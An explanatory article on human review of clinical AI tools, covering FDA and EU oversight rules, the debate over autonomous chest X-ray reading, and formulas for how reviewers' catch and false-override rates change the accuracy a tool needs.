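# Human review of clinical AI advice and the spread of errors between linked tools

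## What are clinical decision support tools, and how are they linked?

Clinical decision support is software that gives patient-specific information or recommendations to someone making a decision about care, such as a doctor choosing a drug or a research coordinator looking for patients who could join a trial. *Exploring Named Entity Recognition Potential* traces the idea to paper systems of the 1960s and 1970s, such as Weed's Symptom Sorting Program of 1968, which used rules to match a patient's symptoms with possible diagnoses. An early electronic system, HELP, followed in 1983 at a hospital in Salt Lake City. Current tools rely on machine learning and language models, and a large hospital may run many at once from different vendors.

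A person is supposed to check the output of most of these tools. The tools take much of their input from the same patient record, which other tools also write to.

### The main kinds of tool

Image readers analyse scans for signs of disease. Some of the strongest evidence for them comes from breast screening. In MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised 105,915 women, software rated the cancer risk of each mammogram in one group. One radiologist then read each scan rated low or intermediate risk and two read each scan rated high risk, with decision support from the software, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. The other group got the usual two readings. The systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it, with 44.2% less reading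 work when they used the software.

Risk scores use several facts about a patient to estimate what will happen. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software. Its *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) gives the example of software that predicts heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. Other scores run in the background on hospital data. For example, the Epic Sepsis Model, from the records company Epic, estimates which inpatients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

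Language models can also suggest diagnoses. The clinician supplies symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, and the model returns a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain them. The FDA describes software with this function that may offer a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable, though a clinician still reviews and finalises the result. A doctor who doubts a suggested diagnosis may have to rethink the whole case, whereas a radiologist checking an image reader can look again at the spot the software marked.

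AI scribes, such as DAX Copilot and Abridge, record the conversation between clinician and patient and draft the clinical note. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* (Togunwa and Platt, 2026) cites one large practice group whose scribe produced notes for more than 2.5 million patient encounters within a year. A scribe that only drafts notes is not strictly decision support, because it makes no recommendations, but it is relevant here because decision support tools use the notes.

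Extraction tools pull facts out of free text and put them in a form that other software can use. Balaji, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Metastasis Extraction From Non–Small Cell Lung Cancer Clinical Notes*, found that metastasis (spread to distant parts of the body) was missing or unknown in the cancer registry for 54% of 1,260 lung cancer patients at Emory University's cancer institute. Their method gathers a patient's notes from 30 days before diagnosis to 30 days after, and keeps the sentences in each note that contain cancer-related keywords, or the whole note if no sentence does. A language model then gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the cancer has spread. The researchers intend the answer as a first pass that narrows what registry or trial staff have to read.

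Trial matchers compare a patient's record with clinical trials' entry criteria to find trials the patient might join. The criteria include the type and stage of a cancer and the treatments a patient has already had. TrialGPT, which uses a language model, retrieves candidate trials, judges the patient against each criterion separately, and then ranks the trials. Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, report that TrialGPT got 87.3% of these judgments right and cut screening time by 42.6% in a user study. They add that nobody has yet shown the same gains in routine work at trial sites.

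### Advisory tools, autonomous tools and forms of review

An advisory tool produces output that a person must accept, change or reject before it takes effect. An autonomous tool's output takes effect without a person approving it. The reviewer is the clinician or staff member who checks the output. Most of the tools above are advisory, partly for legal reasons.

The word "autonomous" can mislead because American medicine also uses it in another sense. The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, which guides the wording of US medical procedure codes, classifies software as assistive, augmentative or autonomous. Assistive software presents relevant data, augmentative software derives a new measure such as a risk score, and autonomous software reaches an interpretation without a physician's involvement. The autonomous class has three levels. At Level I, a physician must still implement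 or reject each recommendation, so the software is an advisory tool by the definition above. Levels II and III do not require a physician to approve each case. Level II software acts unless someone stops it in time, and Level III software starts the treatment or test itself and continues until a physician intervenes.

Human review of the output can take quite different forms, and Utah's prescribing pilots show several. In one pilot, software from the company Doctronic handles renewals of existing prescriptions. During the first phase, a licensed practitioner authorises every request before anything happens to the patient, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

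HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes a newer pilot, for acne treatments, that starts the same way and then reduces physician review. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, the app sends prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician spot-checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month. The app therefore changes from an advisory tool to an autonomous one after the hundredth patient. Reviewing prescriptions after they are sent cannot stop a wrong one from reaching the pharmacy, but it can shorten the time a patient spends on the wrong treatment. Spot-checks do less for individual patients, since at the 10% minimum, 90% of prescriptions are never reviewed. They are mainly useful for estimating how often the app makes mistakes.

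In flag-only review, the reviewer sees only the cases a tool has flagged, not the ones it missed. This is common in prescreening, the first check of records for likely eligibility, before formal screening and consent. A coordinator compares each patient the matcher puts forward with the source record but has no reason to open the other records, so even error-free checking would not find the eligible patients the matcher missed. Wójcik and colleagues point out that these patients are a loss to recruitment that stays largely invisible.

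### Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value

A tool that flags cases can miss a true case or flag a patient who does not have the condition. In the Emory lung cancer study, Balaji and colleagues tested MedGemma, a medical language model that a hospital can run on its own machines, on 116 patients and compared its answers with the cancer registry. The model missed 8 patients with metastasis and wrongly flagged 15 without it. The numbers of patients it correctly flagged and correctly cleared can be calculated from the published accuracy figures.

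| | Registry: metastasis | Registry: no metastasis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flagged metastasis | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Model did not flag it | 8 | 48 | 56 |
| Total | 53 | 63 | 116 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a tool flags, here 45 of 53, or 85%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged, here 48 of 63, or 76%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 45 of 60, or 75%. Computer scientists call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision". A coordinator who sees only the flagged patients can observe the positive predictive value, because one flag in four turns out to be wrong. The coordinator can't work out the sensitivity from those patients, because they don't include the 8 true cases that the tool missed.

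Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. The researchers also asked the model about spread to distant lymph nodes, which the registry recorded in only 2 of the 116 patients. The model found both and wrongly flagged about 9 others. Its specificity was therefore about 92%, higher than before, but its positive predictive value was 18%. Breast screening has the same arithmetic on a larger scale. In an interim analysis of MASAI, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, radiologists using the software recalled 2.2% of women for further tests and found cancer in 6.1 per 1,000. Only 1.5% of women screened were false alarms, yet those false alarms made up roughly seven in ten recalls. (These figures describe radiologists and software together, since a radiologist read every scan.)

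All three measures also depend on what counts as the truth. When the Emory team reread the notes for the 23 disagreements, they judged that the model had been right and the registry wrong in 9 of them. Counting the model as correct in those 9 cases raises the positive predictive value from 75% to 90%. That correction is somewhat generous to the model, because the team reread the notes only where model and registry disagreed and would have missed any error the two shared. By the team's counts, 5 of the model's 8 misses came from patients whose available notes seemed not to contain the information, so a better model would not have helped.

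### How the health record links the tools

The electronic health record is the file that a hospital's staff and software share for each patient. It holds structured fields, such as laboratory values and coded diagnoses, and free text, such as clinic notes and radiology reports. A hospital may buy its tools years apart, from companies that tested them separately and do not work with one another. Once installed, the tools are linked through the record, because one tool writes a note or fills in a field and another reads it. The tool that produces the information is the upstream tool, and a later tool that uses it as input is the downstream tool.

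A single clinic visit can set off several such steps. A scribe drafts the note and the doctor signs it. An extraction tool then copies a diagnosis from the note into a field, which a risk score and a trial matcher may both read the same night. Togunwa and Platt write that clinicians' notes feed quality measures, risk models, decision support and newer AI tools, and warn that omissions or small changes in phrasing can carry through to all of them. They say few studies have looked at this, because evaluations of scribes have mostly concerned clinicians' workload and satisfaction.

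The closest real case they offer is the Epic Sepsis Model, which had poor sensitivity and many false alarms at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. They attribute this to changes in the data and variable documentation. They acknowledge that scribes did not cause these problems, so the case supports the general point that a model's performance depends on what its inputs look like, but it is not evidence about scribes in particular.

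The Emory figures measure how well an extraction tool agrees with a registry, and TrialGPT's 87.3% measures how well a matcher judges single criteria. Because the tools were tested separately, neither result shows how often the matcher will be right when its input comes from the extraction tool.

An invented patient illustrates the link. She is 64 and has non-small cell lung cancer, the most common type of lung cancer. Doctors stage it by the primary tumour (T), the nearby lymph nodes (N) and distant metastasis (M). Distant metastasis makes the cancer stage IV, regardless of the tumour and nodes. Stage III is advanced disease that has not spread to distant parts of the body. Imaging reports describe the tumour but rarely state the stage explicitly, as *Augmenting Large Language Model With Prompt Engineering and Supervised Fine-Tuning* notes, so someone has to work it out.

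Her first scan shows a lung tumour and enlarged lymph nodes in the chest, and her oncologist records the disease as stage III in the first note. A week later, a biopsy confirms that the cancer has spread to her liver, so the disease is stage IV. The hospital's extraction tool takes the stage from the earlier note and writes "III" in the stage field. In the table above, she would be among the patients whose metastasis the tool missed. Mistakes about distant spread are not rare in tests of such tools. In *A software pipeline for medical information extraction with large language models*, which used a language model from 2024, the tool got the M category, which records distant spread, right in 82% of 100 pathology reports on colorectal cancer.

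The same hospital runs a trial matcher from another vendor, and the matcher reads the stage field. The field contains "III", with nothing to indicate that a program entered it or that a later biopsy contradicts it, so the extraction tool's error can spread to the matcher's results.

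## Why are most clinical AI tools built to advise rather than decide?

There are four main reasons to have a person review a tool's output before it affects a patient. Clinicians know things that aren't in the record, treatment choices depend on what patients value, liability stays with a licensed person, and advisory tools face lighter regulation. Clinicians' knowledge and patients' values are reasons to expect review to improve decisions, but liability and regulation would favour advisory tools even if reviewers never caught a mistake.

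### What clinicians know and what patients value

Patient records have gaps, as some of the Emory lung cancer notes did, and a clinician who has examined the patient may know what is missing. In its guidance on decision support, the FDA assumes that the professional weighs the software's recommendation alongside other facts he or she knows.

This only helps if the reviewer has the missing information. In the running example, the oncologist who ordered the biopsy knows that the cancer is stage IV and would reject a recommendation that assumed stage III. A research coordinator who has never met the patient has only the record, as the software does, and many radiologists are in much the same position. The argument also weakens as records improve, because a doctor can write down the missing fact and a scribe that records the visit may capture some of it. The FDA cites no evidence on how often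 a reviewer's knowledge from outside the record leads to a better decision.

Values matter most in the choice of treatment. Suppose the oncologist can offer a trial with weekly hospital visits or standard treatment closer to home. Two patients with identical scans could reasonably choose differently, and better information about the disease would not settle the choice for either of them. Whether the cancer has reached the liver, on the other hand, doesn't depend on what the patient wants, so this reason does little to explain why extraction tools and image readers are advisory. (Values do affect where a developer or hospital sets the threshold for a flag, since a lower threshold finds more true cases and raises more false alarms. But a reviewer of individual cases doesn't set it.)

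Software can also take preferences as an input. One of the FDA's examples is a program that drafts treatment plans for people with cognitive impairment, using their preferences as well as their diagnosis, age and other illnesses. A professional then revises and finalises the plan. Because the values are the patient's, they are strictly a reason to ask the patient. A clinician who approves a plan without asking can be wrong about what the patient wants, just as the software can.

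### Liability

A clinician who orders a treatment answers to a licensing board and, through malpractice law, to the patient, but software holds no licence. In *AI and Chest X-Rays*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, Stanford chest radiologist Eun Kyoung Hong says that generative models cannot take legal responsibility for the X-ray reports they write, and that no legal framework exists for assigning responsibility when AI misses a finding. A developer that sells an autonomous tool under those conditions takes on a risk of unknown size. If it sells the same software as an advisory tool, it can argue that the clinician who accepted the advice made the decision.

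That explains much commercial behaviour, but it is a weak justification for the design, because the person who pays after an error isn't necessarily the one best placed to prevent it. Lawmakers and regulators can also move the responsibility. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing health care providers have lobbied the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. A developer that had to pay for wrong outputs would lose this reason for selling advice, though it might still want a reviewer to catch errors before they led to claims.

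### The US exemption for decision support

The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 excludes some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, so developers can sell it without the FDA clearance or approval that many devices need. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria. The examples below come from the FDA's guidance, and some of those that don't qualify fail more than one criterion.

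| Criterion | Software that meets it | Software that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a test or sensor | Uses blood glucose results from the laboratory | Analyses readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
| 2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information | Uses a radiologist's written report of low bone density | Reads a file of genetic variants from a sequencing machine |
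| 3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional | Ranks treatment options for a patient's glaucoma | Calculates insulin doses for patients to use themselves |
| 4. The professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation | Lists treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient matches the guidelines | Lists follow-up options after a mammogram without showing what influenced them |

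Under Criterion 1, the law treats every program that reads medical images as a device, even though a radiologist can check its output independently by looking at the same image. The exemption therefore can't explain why breast-screening software is advisory. It better explains why tools that work from text and laboratory values are advisory.

Developers of image readers may have a different regulatory reason to keep a person involved. In August 2026 the FDA's device centre published a discussion paper on generative AI. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA paper rates risk by the tool's autonomy, from purely informational output to fully autonomous action, and by the harm from relying on a wrong output. The paper is not guidance and does not bind the FDA. US law does not forbid autonomy, and the FDA has authorised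 software that screens for diabetic eye disease without a clinician reading the images.

Criterion 4 most directly favors an advisory design. The software must be intended to let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends that developers state who should use the software and for which patients, list the required inputs and data quality, and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. The output should also show the relevant facts about the patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected values.

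Two of the FDA's examples are nearly the same product. Both search a database of clinical studies using the patient's diagnosis and demographics, then return a ranked list of drugs. One ranks chemotherapy drugs, identifies the full reports of the studies, and points out those that best match the patient, so it meets criterion 4. The other ranks depression treatments but doesn't provide the full reports or identify the closest studies, so it is a device. The distinction depends on whether a doctor could retrace the rankings, not on how good they are.

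The criterion concerns what the developer intends and supplies. The FDA says some developers may need usability testing, but it doesn't ask for evidence that clinicians check recommendations in daily use. Disclosing inputs also has limits when one tool feeds another. A program that recommended treatment for the invented patient could list "stage III" among its inputs, as the FDA recommends, and a busy reader would see nothing unusual, because the value is out of date but not missing, corrupted or unexpected.

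### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on January 6, 2026, and issued a small correction on January 29. The January 6 text still referred to time-critical decisions under criterion 3, which the National Law Review suggested might be an oversight. The FDA describes its correction as deleting a reference of that kind. The guidance explains how the FDA interprets the law and is not binding.

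The largest change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Under the 2022 guidance, a program was a device if it offered one answer instead of a list of options, or if it calculated a patient's risk of a specific disease (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*). The FDA still holds that a specific output or directive fails criterion 3, but it now says it will not enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA can withdraw this leniency whenever it chooses, more easily than it could reverse a change in its reading of the law.

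The old rule was awkward when only one option made medical sense, because developers still seemed to need to list several. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) welcomes the change for that reason, but points out that the FDA has not explained how developers should decide whether only one option is clinically appropriate. The change may also make careless acceptance easier, because a doctor who sees a single option can agree to it without comparing it with others.

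The FDA has changed its reasoning about time-critical decisions more than its policy. In 2022 it treated urgent software as failing criterion 3, which concerns recommendations. It now relies mainly on criterion 4, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for urgent advice. Alarms for sepsis or stroke remain devices, as do programs that predict a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours. The FDA will not enforce the requirements for similar programs that predict future risk without that time limit. Covington notes that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical".

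In the guidance, the FDA defines automation bias as people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. It says this bias can lead a clinician to follow wrong advice, or to fail to act because no prompt appeared. It also says that urgency makes the bias worse, and that it will consider both the level of automation and the time pressure when it decides whether a professional can really review a recommendation. The guidance's only citation for the bias is a 2004 aerospace conference paper by M. L. Cummings. Later research in clinics measures more directly how often clinicians accept wrong advice.

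The FDA is right that a person with no time to check a program's advice cannot review it independently, but time pressure also comes from workload. A program for routine decisions can meet criterion 4 even if the hospital gives its doctors thirty seconds per case.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that suit each system's risks, autonomy and setting. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. The article names automation bias and requires that overseers can remain aware of it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people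 with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve each medical output. An autonomous tool could comply if staff could monitor, override and shut it down. European law therefore gives developers less reason than the US exemption does to require a clinician's approval in every case. However, the clinician's role can affect whether the Act's high-risk rules apply.

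Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026) explains that a medical AI tool is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the EU's device rules require an outside body to assess it. Some assessments have concluded that an AI scribe might not be a device if it only drafts a record entry for a doctor to confirm. But the article describes a push to treat scribes as devices, including as devices that need outside assessment.

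These obligations do not yet apply to medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The obligations will apply to high-risk AI in products under EU safety legislation, including medical devices, from August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They will apply earlier, from December 2, 2027, to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education.

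The rules could change again before 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making the device rules the primary framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). On December 3, 2026 the European Parliament's health committee backed removing requirements that appear in both sets of rules and asked the Commission for rules tailored to AI devices. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee also wants health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. The full Parliament expects to vote between December 14 and 17, and negotiations with member states would follow. Germany's TÜV association, whose members test and certify products, has warned against taking medical devices out of the AI Act, according to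 *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026).

### Responsibility without control

Both legal systems assume that the person checking a tool can affect the outcome. Critics object that a reviewer may be required to check the tool without the time, information or authority to do it properly. After an error the reviewer takes the blame, even though the developer built the tool and the hospital chose it and set the workload. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

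Records of what reviewers did may not show whether they had real control. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%, while the number of scans each read per month nearly doubled. They may have learned when to trust the software, or they may have checked less carefully. A radiologist sued over a wrongly accepted finding would struggle to prove that they had really checked it.

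One reply is to give reviewers real control. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose five levels of autonomy, from providing information to managing care adaptively. At the middle level, software prepares an order ready to carry out, but a person must give explicit, informed authorisation for that case before the software releases it. A click from someone who hasn't seen the evidence would not be informed. Liu and Liu also want organisations to withhold, downgrade or suspend a tool's permissions when the conditions for using it safely fail. Criterion 4 and Article 14 also support real control, but neither sets a minimum time for review, so a hospital can meet the formal requirements and still overload its staff.

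The providers lobbying the FDA want to shift responsibility to developers instead. That seems fair for faults that no clinician could detect. It seems less fair when a doctor ignores an obvious contradiction between the advice and the patient's record, and it would do little about hospitals that give doctors too little time to check the advice.

Defenders of review can also answer that it may be unfair to doctors without making patients worse off. A doctor who catches a quarter of a tool's errors protects the patients those errors would have affected, even if the law is too harsh on the doctor for missing the rest. But whether review helps patients overall depends on how many errors doctors catch and how often they change correct outputs to wrong ones.

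### The dispute over autonomy

If review is often nominal, a hospital could also remove it and make someone else responsible for the tool. Saurabh Jha, a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued for doing this with chest X-rays at the Radiological Society's meeting in December 2025. Warren Gefter, a retired head of chest radiology at the same university, argued against it.

Jha argued that hospitals now take so many chest X-rays that the chest X-ray has become a data point for managing disease rather than a diagnostic test, often used to confirm that a tube is in the right place. Carey reports in *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* that Jha compared it to a white blood cell count, which a machine produces and no pathologist repeats. For X-rays from portable machines, he would have AI report the position of tubes and lines, any change in the amount of air in the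 lungs, and any collapsed lung, while radiologists did quality control. Klenske reported in the society's conference bulletin that Jha also said radiologists perform worse with AI in some studies, and asked what the software is for if a radiologist must check every image.

Gefter replied that AI is not accurate, reliable or comprehensive enough to read all chest X-rays alone. His examples included software that reported an artificial hip on a chest X-ray and software that referred to earlier scans that did not exist. He also said that hospitals lack reliable ways to detect in real time when a tool's performance is getting worse. He argued that people and software make different kinds of mistakes, so each can compensate for the other.

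Gefter and Jha are closer than their positions suggest. Gefter accepts autonomous AI for narrow tasks, such as identifying normal X-rays or screening for tuberculosis where the disease is common and resources are scarce. He would also let AI handle high-certainty findings and pass the rest to a radiologist. Jha wants only a three-item report from portable X-rays. They disagree about whether a routine hospital X-ray is a narrow task. Jha's comparison with a blood count is weakest here, because a blood count measures a quantity that someone chose to measure, while an X-ray can show a tumour that nobody was looking for. Even reporting on tubes may be hard, since audience members said that training AI to recognise every device and its correct position would be an enormous job.

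Hong, who judged the debate, endorsed neither side outright. She estimated that 15–20% of AI-generated reports contain unsupported statements. According to RSNA, the figure ranged from 5% to 55% across four models she compared. These figures are evidence against letting a model write full reports alone, but weaker evidence against Jha's three-item version, which gives a model less room to invent things. They are also about a year old, and Hong expected developers to solve the problem very soon. She cited a trial of nearly 12,000 chest X-rays in which AI drafts cut reading time from about 189 seconds to 160. Review therefore does not cancel out the benefit of AI, contrary to what Jha implied, although a 15% saving is modest.

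The evidence for autonomy is stronger for normal X-rays. RSNA's *Using AI to Exclude Pathology on X-rays* describes a study in which software could have reported more than 20% of all chest X-rays at a hospital by itself, with fewer clinically relevant errors than existing practice. The researchers tested it on past images, and one of them, Plesner, said that it needed a trial in live use before wide adoption. Some hospital leaders want to go much further. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said that AI could already replace a great many radiologists. In AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, Rishi Seth of Rad AI, a company that sells software to radiologists, responds that AI does not yet replicate their judgement.

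Developers are still mostly asking regulators to consider tools that advise rather than decide. In 2026 the FDA gave its breakthrough designation, which speeds up development and review but does not permit sale, to at least two generative tools for chest X-rays. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes both as drafting findings for a physician to check.

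Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research propose that radiologists and AI divide the work instead of doing the same task together. They argue that radiologists with AI assistance sometimes defer to it too much and sometimes show "automation neglect", dismissing it when it is right. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* sets out three arrangements. AI can go first, for instance summarising the patient's record before the radiologist reads the scan. The radiologist can go first, and AI can then write the report and suggest follow-up. Or the hospital can allocate cases, with AI handling some alone, radiologists handling others, and both working on the rest. Rajpurkar and Topol expect hospitals to mix these arrangements, and they call for pilot programmes and a new clinical certification system before wide use.

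Dividing the work makes a radiologist less likely to defer to AI on a shared task, but it creates other risks. If AI first summarises the invented patient's record, the radiologist may read that the patient has stage III cancer before looking at anything else. Case allocation can remove review altogether. In one of the proposal's examples, AI clears normal results and sends only abnormal ones to a radiologist. This is flag-only review, and the tool acts autonomously on the cases it clears.

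## How accurate must a tool be if a person checks its output?

A hospital can accept a less accurate tool if a person checks its output. How much less accurate can be calculated, and it depends on the catch rate (the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer notices and corrects) and the false override rate (the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes).

### The error rate after review

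Suppose a person reviews every output. Call the tool's error rate e, the catch rate d and the false override rate f. A wrong output survives if the reviewer misses it, which happens in e(1 − d) of all cases. A new error appears if the reviewer changes a correct output, which happens in (1 − e)f of all cases. The error rate after review, E, is the sum of the two:

E = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

To find the least accurate tool that a hospital could accept, set E equal to the highest final error rate it will tolerate, T, and solve for e:

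e = (T − f)/(1 − d − f)

This works when d + f is below 1. (If d + f equals 1, the final error rate is f however often the tool errs.)

Suppose the target is a final error rate of 2% and the false override rate is 0.5%. If the reviewer catches 80% of errors, the tool can be wrong in up to about 7.7% of cases and still meet the target. Over 10,000 cases, that tool would make 769 errors. The reviewer would correct 615 of them, miss 154, and wrongly change 46 correct outputs, leaving 200 errors. If the reviewer catches only 40% of errors, the tool can be wrong in up to about 2.5% of cases, slightly more than the 2% the hospital could accept without a reviewer.

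The table gives the highest tolerable error rate for the tool under the same 2% target.

| Catch rate | No false overrides | 0.5% false overrides | 1.5% false overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 33% | 14% |
| 80% | 10% | 7.7% | 2.7% |
| 60% | 5.0% | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| 40% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| 25% | 2.7% | 2.0% | 0.7% |

Where a figure in the table is below 2%, the tool must be more accurate with the reviewer than without one. If f exceeds T, no tool is accurate enough. For example, if a reviewer wrongly changes 3% of correct outputs, the final error rate is 3% even with a flawless tool, and any errors the tool makes add to that.

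Review lowers the error rate only if the reviewer corrects more outputs than they spoil, so ed must exceed (1 − e)f. If the reviewer wrongly overrides 0.5% of correct outputs, they must catch about 5% of the errors from a tool that errs in 10% of cases, about 25% if it errs in 2%, and about 50% if it errs in 1%. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted patient messages, so some real reviewers may be close to one of these thresholds. The formula counts all errors equally, however, and a reviewer who stops dangerous errors but introduces trivial ones could be worth having even if the error rate rises.

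Checking can work much better when the reviewer rereads the whole scan. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (2025) compared software that detects brain bleeds with radiologists who could see the software's results. On the same CT scans, the software gave 293 false alarms and missed 45 bleeds, while the radiologists gave 4 false alarms and missed 12. The radiologists therefore avoided at least 95% of the software's errors and made errors on at most about 0.5% of the scans it got right. But they were interpreting the scans themselves, so the result reflects their own skill at least as much as their checking of the software.

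### When the tool and the reviewer fail on the same cases

The formula is exact only if d describes how the reviewer performs on the errors this tool makes. A hospital rarely knows that figure and may substitute the reviewer's general accuracy, which is too optimistic if the reviewer and the tool tend to get the same cases wrong.

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, give a hypothetical example in which clinicians working alone get 9.5% of 1,000 cases wrong and a language model gets 7.5% wrong. Both are wrong in 1.5% of cases, compared with about 0.7% if their errors were independent. The clinicians are therefore wrong on 20% of the cases the model gets wrong, about twice their overall error rate. They would catch at most 80% of the model's errors, rather than the 90.5% a hospital might assume from their overall accuracy. With the 2% target and 0.5% false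 overrides, this difference lowers the model's tolerable error rate from 16.7% to 7.7%.

Software engineers have met the same problem. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which 27 separately developed versions of a program each ran a million tests. Versions failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, and even programs that work quite differently can fail on them.

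A reviewer may also make the same mistake as the tool because both read the same incomplete record. A coordinator with only the notes from the Emory study could have corrected at most 3 of the model's 8 misses, because the other 5 patients' notes seemed to lack the information. The invented patient's case is slightly different because her biopsy result exists. A reviewer who opens it will correct her stage, but one who only compares the tool's "III" with the note it came from will confirm the mistake.

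Evidence on how much errors overlap is mixed. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (Damar and Yaman, 2026) compared commercial software with one emergency physician on chest X-rays from 920 patients, using CT scans taken within four hours as the reference. The software missed 37% of nodules and masses, and the physician missed 67%. If their errors were independent, both would have missed about 24.7%. Both actually missed 22.4%, so there was no sign of a shared weakness. Even so, the physician found only 39% of those the software missed, which shows that independent errors help little when the reviewer is weak at the task. The physician had no clinical information and never saw the software's answers, so the study can't show what happens when a person reviews the software's output in practice.

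Some evidence from breast screening suggests that the cancers radiologists miss are also harder for AI to detect, although it still finds most of them. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, studied 729 cancers from an Australian programme in which two radiologists read every scan. A panel looked back at earlier mammograms and judged that the radiologists had missed a visible cancer in about a quarter of these cases. Two AI models detected 83% and 80% of the missed cancers, compared with 90% and 87% of those that the radiologists had detected at screening.

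Physicians and language models also make partly overlapping errors on written diagnostic cases. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), language models failed to list the correct diagnosis in 34–54% of cases, depending on the model. Individual physicians listed it in 30–38% of the cases that a model missed. The physicians worked separately from the models, and their answers may be less independent when one sees the other's. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial in which the model included every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when it answered second, but in only 3% when it answered first. A clinician who reads the model's answer first may be influenced in the same way.

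Amoei and colleagues want each hospital to measure the overlap between its clinicians' errors and a model's before adopting the model. Clinicians would record their own diagnoses, the model would work from the same information, and evaluators would count the cases in which one, both or neither was wrong. This measures the right thing, but it needs many cases. They suggest, as an example, a limit of 1.2 times the overlap expected by chance. By their calculation, a clinician and model with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits of 20,000. Someone has to establish the correct answer for every case, so few hospitals could afford an audit large enough to be reliable.

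### When errors become rare

The catch rate may also fall as the tool improves, because a person who rarely finds a mistake has less reason to look for one. If the hospital measured d on an earlier, less accurate version of the tool, the formula would then set the required accuracy too low.

There is little direct evidence on how accurate a tool must be if a person checks its output. The clearest treatment comes from outside medicine. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) presents a mathematical model of people checking AI drafts, in which each extra minute of checking is less likely to turn up an error. In its example, finding an error that is there takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten minutes, and an error that gets through takes up ten hours later. A worker who wants to minimise total time should stop checking if the tool errs in fewer than about 0.85% of drafts, which is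 5 ÷ (600 − 10), with times in minutes.

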